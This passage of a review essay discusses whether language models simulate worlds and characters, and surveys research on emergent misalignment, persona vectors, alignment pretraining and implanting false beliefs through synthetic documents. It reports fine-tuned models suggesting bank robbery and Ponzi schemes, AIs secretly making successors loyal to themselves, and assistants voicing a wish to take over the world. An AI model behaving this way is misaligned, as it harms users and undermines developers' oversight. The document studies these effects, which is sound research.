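The models probably had some of this ability before this training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better predictions in the science game when given three examples, with no change to its weights. In another of the Qwen Team's experiments, the final stage of training used only a computer's command line, yet the model's score for predicting web search results rose by 11.8 points. Training on commands can't have supplied facts about the web, so it must have strengthened something more general, such as checking the history before answering or following the expected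 format.

A model fine-tuned to predict the state of a world may still use that ability less when it writes a story. The fine-tuning penalises every error in the predicted state, whereas little ordinary text depends on where a particular object is. This fits the results from novel-writing systems, in which the same model could fill in a record of the story but wrote more contradictions when it had no record to use.

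A model that scores poorly as a simulator may still be able to follow a story. *GlobeBench* can fail a model for one wrong number after dozens of actions, and few stories depend on that much precision.

### Simulation or rule-following

A language model that follows written rules can still be simulating a world. A program that simulates the planets also applies rules that someone wrote down. It is a simulation because it applies those rules to the current state, stores the result and starts the next step from there.

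Chen and colleagues take the low scores with brief rules as a sign that models rely on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the worlds work. That seems unfair for the runs without feedback. If the rules mention a leak in a space station but not its rate, nobody can calculate the pressure an hour later. The models were much better at predicting which rules would apply (0.28 to 0.50) than at predicting the resulting values, as one would expect if they lacked the numbers.

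The text games are a better test of what models already know, because the games' rules mostly follow common sense. When Wang and colleagues removed the human-written rules, GPT-4's score on complete transitions fell only from 59.9% to 54.1%. On changes that no action caused directly, it fell from 38.6% to 24.4%. Most stories also don't explain how water and fire ordinarily behave, so a storyteller needs this kind of knowledge more than the ability to follow written rules.

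An example from Zhang separates applying a rule from tracking its later effects. In it, a service limits how much each user can request, and an edit to its code makes it reject any request for an amount of 1. The new rule rejects three of the later requests. Three other responses change only because the rejected requests were never added to the users' totals. A model could predict the three rejections by comparing each request with the new rule. To predict the other three responses, it has to work out how the rejections changed the totals and apply the new totals to later requests.

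## How stories change what a model does

A story can change what a chatbot does in two ways. Someone can put the story in the chatbot's context, for instance by telling it to play Oswin, who has stolen a key and plans to lie about it. If the chatbot also answers a shop's email, it may then lie to a real customer. This effect depends on the story's text and should end when that text is deleted. Developers can instead train a model on thousands of stories in which assistants steal keys. Training changes the model's weights, so it could affect conversations that never mention Oswin.

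### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the helpful assistant in a chatbot is itself something like a character in a story. All three work at Anthropic. They credit the idea to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others, but they apply it to chat models after all their training, whereas Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models. The argument has three premises:

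1. Learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many characters.
2. Chat training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.
3. Training that gives evidence about the Assistant's character in one situation changes how it behaves in others.

If all three are true, training a chatbot to do something nasty in one narrow setting should make it nastier in general.

The first premise has the best support. The model trained on Andreas's toy encyclopedia and the network trained on product reviews both learned something about authors without being given labels. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model much as Andreas does, as a mixture of possible speakers. It compares seven base models with their chat versions on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned about the same probability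 to people's actual replies as to their own, while the chat models assigned much higher probability to their own.

Base models capture the variety of human conversation fairly well. This doesn't show that they represent individual speakers, because we can write any distribution over replies as a mixture of speakers. Evidence that they do has to come from their activations.

### Whether chat training selects a character

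If chat training selects an existing character, the base model's activations should already contain something like the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found a direction in activation space with the Assistant at one extreme, near helpful professionals. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters of that kind. Pushing a chat model's activations away from the Assistant extreme makes the model "forget" that it is an AI assistant.

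Marks and colleagues warn that representations left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than those created by chat training. If so, researchers would find mostly old representations even if chat training had created many new ones.

Claude models have sometimes described themselves as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers would have no reason to train a chatbot to say this, so it probably comes from the human characters in the model's training text.

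Chat training seems to change how well a model plays other people, not only which character it plays by default. Kang and colleagues found that chat models told to continue a conversation as the user produced less human-like replies than the base models did. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since only the chat models received instructions.

### Bad advice and bad character

The main evidence for the third premise is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained chat models further on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the text presented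 the insecure code as educational.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained copies of GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and tested them on 44 prompts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The copies trained on correct advice showed no such change.

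The wrong answers did more than teach GPT-4o to imitate a nasty text. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding it for inaccurate replies. The reward is a single number, which contains much less information than 6,000 written answers, but o3-mini became misaligned too. A "bad boy" persona sometimes came up in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of misalignment is easy to produce because the model already has a representation of it.

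Marks and colleagues explain the effect as a change in the evidence about who is speaking. If x is a request and y is the reply used in training, then for two possible characters, A and B,

P(A | x, y) / P(B | x, y) = [P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)] × [P(A | x) / P(B | x)].

Suppose 50% of a malicious programmer's programs contain a flaw, compared with 2% of a conscientious programmer's. Finding a flaw in a program then multiplies the odds that its programmer is malicious by 25. But if the user asks for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both programmers will usually supply it, so the flaw is almost no evidence of character.

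This fits the results with educational code and with *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, researchers train on the same bad replies but add a request for them to each prompt, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. But they think it would go too far to treat all chat training as a change in the odds of existing characters.

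The change of character is also far from complete. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later studied four smaller models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice.

### Directions for traits

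A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". To find one, researchers compare replies that show the trait with replies that don't. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

v = mean(h, with the trait) − mean(h, without it).

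Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along v. Marks and colleagues report that in Runjin Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, training data, instructions and examples in the prompt could all shift a model's activations along the same vectors. A story may therefore affect the same part of a model's activations whether it appears in the training data or in the prompt.

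Wang and colleagues searched for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Liu, Joshi and colleagues used to find features of stories. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice, and then the ten that most affected misalignment. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. In ordinary text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

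Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Only about a fifth of the features they selected worked, but random features from the same lists almost never did.

### Villains on the web

If these features come from stories about villains, training on such stories might be enough to make a model misaligned. To test where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated them most strongly. They found descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. The models' training data isn't public, so these documents show only what kind of text may have produced the features.

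They then paired a thousand of the documents with suitable user requests and trained models to reply with the documents. These replies kept the original human writing, with only web clutter removed. For a second set, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request and reply from each document, using it only as a starting point.

When Gemma 3 27B was trained on the human-written replies at the highest learning rate, 4.6% of its answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. With the replies by GPT-4o-mini, 10.4% were misaligned and 9.6% were incoherent. Replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote from random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers, so the villainous content mattered.

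The contrast between human and synthetic writing is smaller than it looks. Incoherent answers couldn't count as misaligned, and among Gemma 3's coherent answers the misalignment rates were roughly 7% and 12%. At the lowest learning rate, neither set had much effect, with 2.5% of answers misaligned after training on the human-written replies and 2.1% after training on the synthetic ones.

Both sets had requests and replies, so this format alone can't explain the remaining difference. The synthetic replies may work better because they sound like an assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training might attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. On that reading, a story about a villain teaches a model what villains are like, but the assistant becomes a villain only when the model trains on text closer to the assistant's own voice.

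### Stories about AI

Stories about artificial intelligence might be an exception, because the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues write that many fictional AIs, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, are bad role models. They report that assistants early in chat training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Nothing in Claude's chat training would plausibly reward that goal. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and say that Anthropic has already trained on such material.

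In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fiction with hostile machines. They trained other models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. Some models received these documents throughout training and others only near the end.

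The test had 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions but not from the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column gives results after chat training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

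| Training text | Covered questions, base model | Other questions, base model | Covered questions, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Badly behaved AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
| Badly behaved AIs, last 1% of training | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Well-behaved AIs, last 1% of training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

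Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that survived chat training and extended to situations the documents didn't cover. When documents about badly behaved AIs were included throughout training, the finished chat model made *fewer* misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Descriptions of malign AI made the finished assistant more malign only when the model saw them late in training, though Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that effect in general. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for chat training to remove.

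In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues tested two sets of stories, and both were far less effective than the documents about high-stakes choices. One set was 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token.

Fiction can influence what a model does. The more effective documents, which included science fiction passages and film plots, closely resembled the test questions. The long stories, by contrast, were mostly plot and scenery, and they rarely put the AI in the kind of situation the questions described.

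The test is narrow, because a model that picks the letter of the better option may not take that option when it controls an email account. The researchers trained each model only once, and the models are much less capable than current frontier models. In another experiment, the good documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Stories contain facts as well as characters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model a false fact in its prompt with training the fact into its weights. They wrote a detailed description of a world where the fact was true and had a language model produce 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For the prompted version, they used the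 most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.

One of the 24 false facts was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. Both methods made the model apply such facts to indirectly related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

When the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it really believed, the trained model mostly kept to the implanted fact, while the prompted model abandoned it much more often. The trained model also kept to the fact when a second model argued with it for several turns. Linear probes showed that trained-in facts often resembled genuine knowledge in the activations, while prompted ones did not.

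Trained-in claims were less robust when they contradicted basic science. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model treat a fact in the prompt like one it learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact. They then put new facts in the tag. They counted a reply as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in its answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions, the share of such replies rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

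The original model's answers usually agreed with a fact in the tag, but they nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. When the tag held a false fact, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" prominently in the original model's activations but not in the newly trained model's.

The lens had been fitted to the original model, so it may work less well on the new one. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on a single false fact still showed those words for other false facts.

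A model can act on a premise that its activations represent as false, much as an actor drinks cold tea as if it were whisky. From the outside, this can look the same as acting on a premise the model represents as true, but the activations differ. However, Sutradhar and Roger found that their method added little to tests of small models' behaviour, partly because those models often already acted as if the facts in an ordinary prompt were true.

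### Real or fictional

A model that has read thousands of novels hasn't thereby learned that wizards exist. Sutradhar and Roger measured how well models keep the two apart by asking whether something was real or fictional and recording the probability of "real". If R is a set of 24 real things and F a set of 24 fictional ones, then

separation = mean P(real), over R − mean P(real), over F.

Some of the fictional things were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as a river called the Ondari. The original model was good at telling both kinds from real things. Models trained on documents about one false fact largely lost this ability, even though the documents weren't about Hogwarts or the Ondari. The model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of it.

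So the damage depends on how the false material appears in training. News reports and textbook chapters are written as fact, while the model may associate the false claims with the tag. A label such as "an extract from a novel" might work similarly, but the tag isn't a good substitute for one, because Sutradhar and Roger also put true facts in it so that it wouldn't signal falsehood.

Testing a fiction label directly would require three copies of a model. One would train on documents about the 450°F cakes, another on the same documents labelled as extracts from a novel, and the third on unrelated novels. If the label works, the second copy should describe the recipe in the novel correctly and still recommend 350°F for a real oven. The third copy would show how much training on fiction in general changes the answers.

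### More than a role-player?

Chat training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when this serves those goals. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and all the goals are the Assistant's. An intermediate view is that the model has a simple mechanism for switching characters. If training rewards keeping users engaged, for example, the model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim.

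They think characters probably explain most of what current models do. Chat training consists almost entirely of conversations that a helpful person could have, and a model can easily fit them by reusing a character. But reinforcement learning has produced goal-directed programs from scratch, such as those that play Go, so more reinforcement learning could weaken the argument.

One experiment is hard to reconcile with pure role-play. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means a simple question about dice, and tails a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more attractive task held across 50 versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model gave each side about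 an even chance.

The Assistant isn't speaking in that message, and its preferences shouldn't affect a coin. Chat training has therefore changed how the model predicts events in the text, as well as how it writes the Assistant's lines. This could reflect goals outside the character, or a general tendency to steer away from harmful text, since the same model changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one of which the model prefers, would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the coin does not behave as it would in a simulation that follows the rules of its own world.

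### A trait or a world

A language model could produce all of the results on emergent misalignment without having a model of a world. A persona vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the activations at every token, whatever has happened in the text. It has no states and no transition rule. If training on bad car advice pushes the activations towards "malicious", the language model will recommend robbing a bank even if it doesn't represent a garage, a car or a customer.

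Let t(s) be how strongly a story s moves the model towards some trait, and q(s) the situation at the end of the story. If a trait direction is the whole explanation, the probability of an action a is

P(a | s) = f(t(s)),

so two stories that evoke the trait equally should have the same effect. If the model also uses a represented world, then

P(a | s) = f(t(s), q(s)),

and a change in the facts should change the action even when the trait stays the same.

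The implanted beliefs come closer to the second equation, because the model applies a specific fact to ovens, kitchens and budgets. But the description behind the documents already included some of the fact's consequences, and a model can combine one fact with general knowledge without tracking any events. The gravity example also shows that the model may use an implanted fact in one setting and reject it in another.

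A better experiment would make the right action depend on both a trait and an event. Suppose a chatbot can open either of two lockers in a test environment. Its context contains a story in which Oswin's clock is in locker 1 and a stranger's bag is in locker 2. In one version, Mara swaps the contents. In the other, she swaps them and then swaps them back. The two versions have the same tone and characters, and neither includes the clock's final location. Oswin then asks the chatbot for his clock.

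A helpful character should open locker 2 in the first version and locker 1 in the second. A thief who wants the bag should do the reverse. The researcher would add a persona vector for dishonesty and check whether the choice flips in both versions. Then, without changing the trait, the researcher would copy the activations that represent the clock's location from one version into the other and check whether the choice flips again.

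If only the persona vector consistently affects the choice, the experiment gives no evidence that the story's events guide the action. If both changes affect the choice, alone and together, the chatbot's action depends on what is true in the story as well as on the kind of character it is playing. To test the effect of training, researchers could put the facts about the lockers in a model's training documents and leave the story out of the context.

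The same design could also test whether a model simulates a whole plot around the Assistant, a possibility that Marks and colleagues raise. In a story like *Breaking Bad*, a decent character gradually becomes corrupt without having planned it. If a model continued such a plot, the Assistant's behavior would depend on how far the story had progressed, so testing its traits early in the story might not reveal what it would do later.
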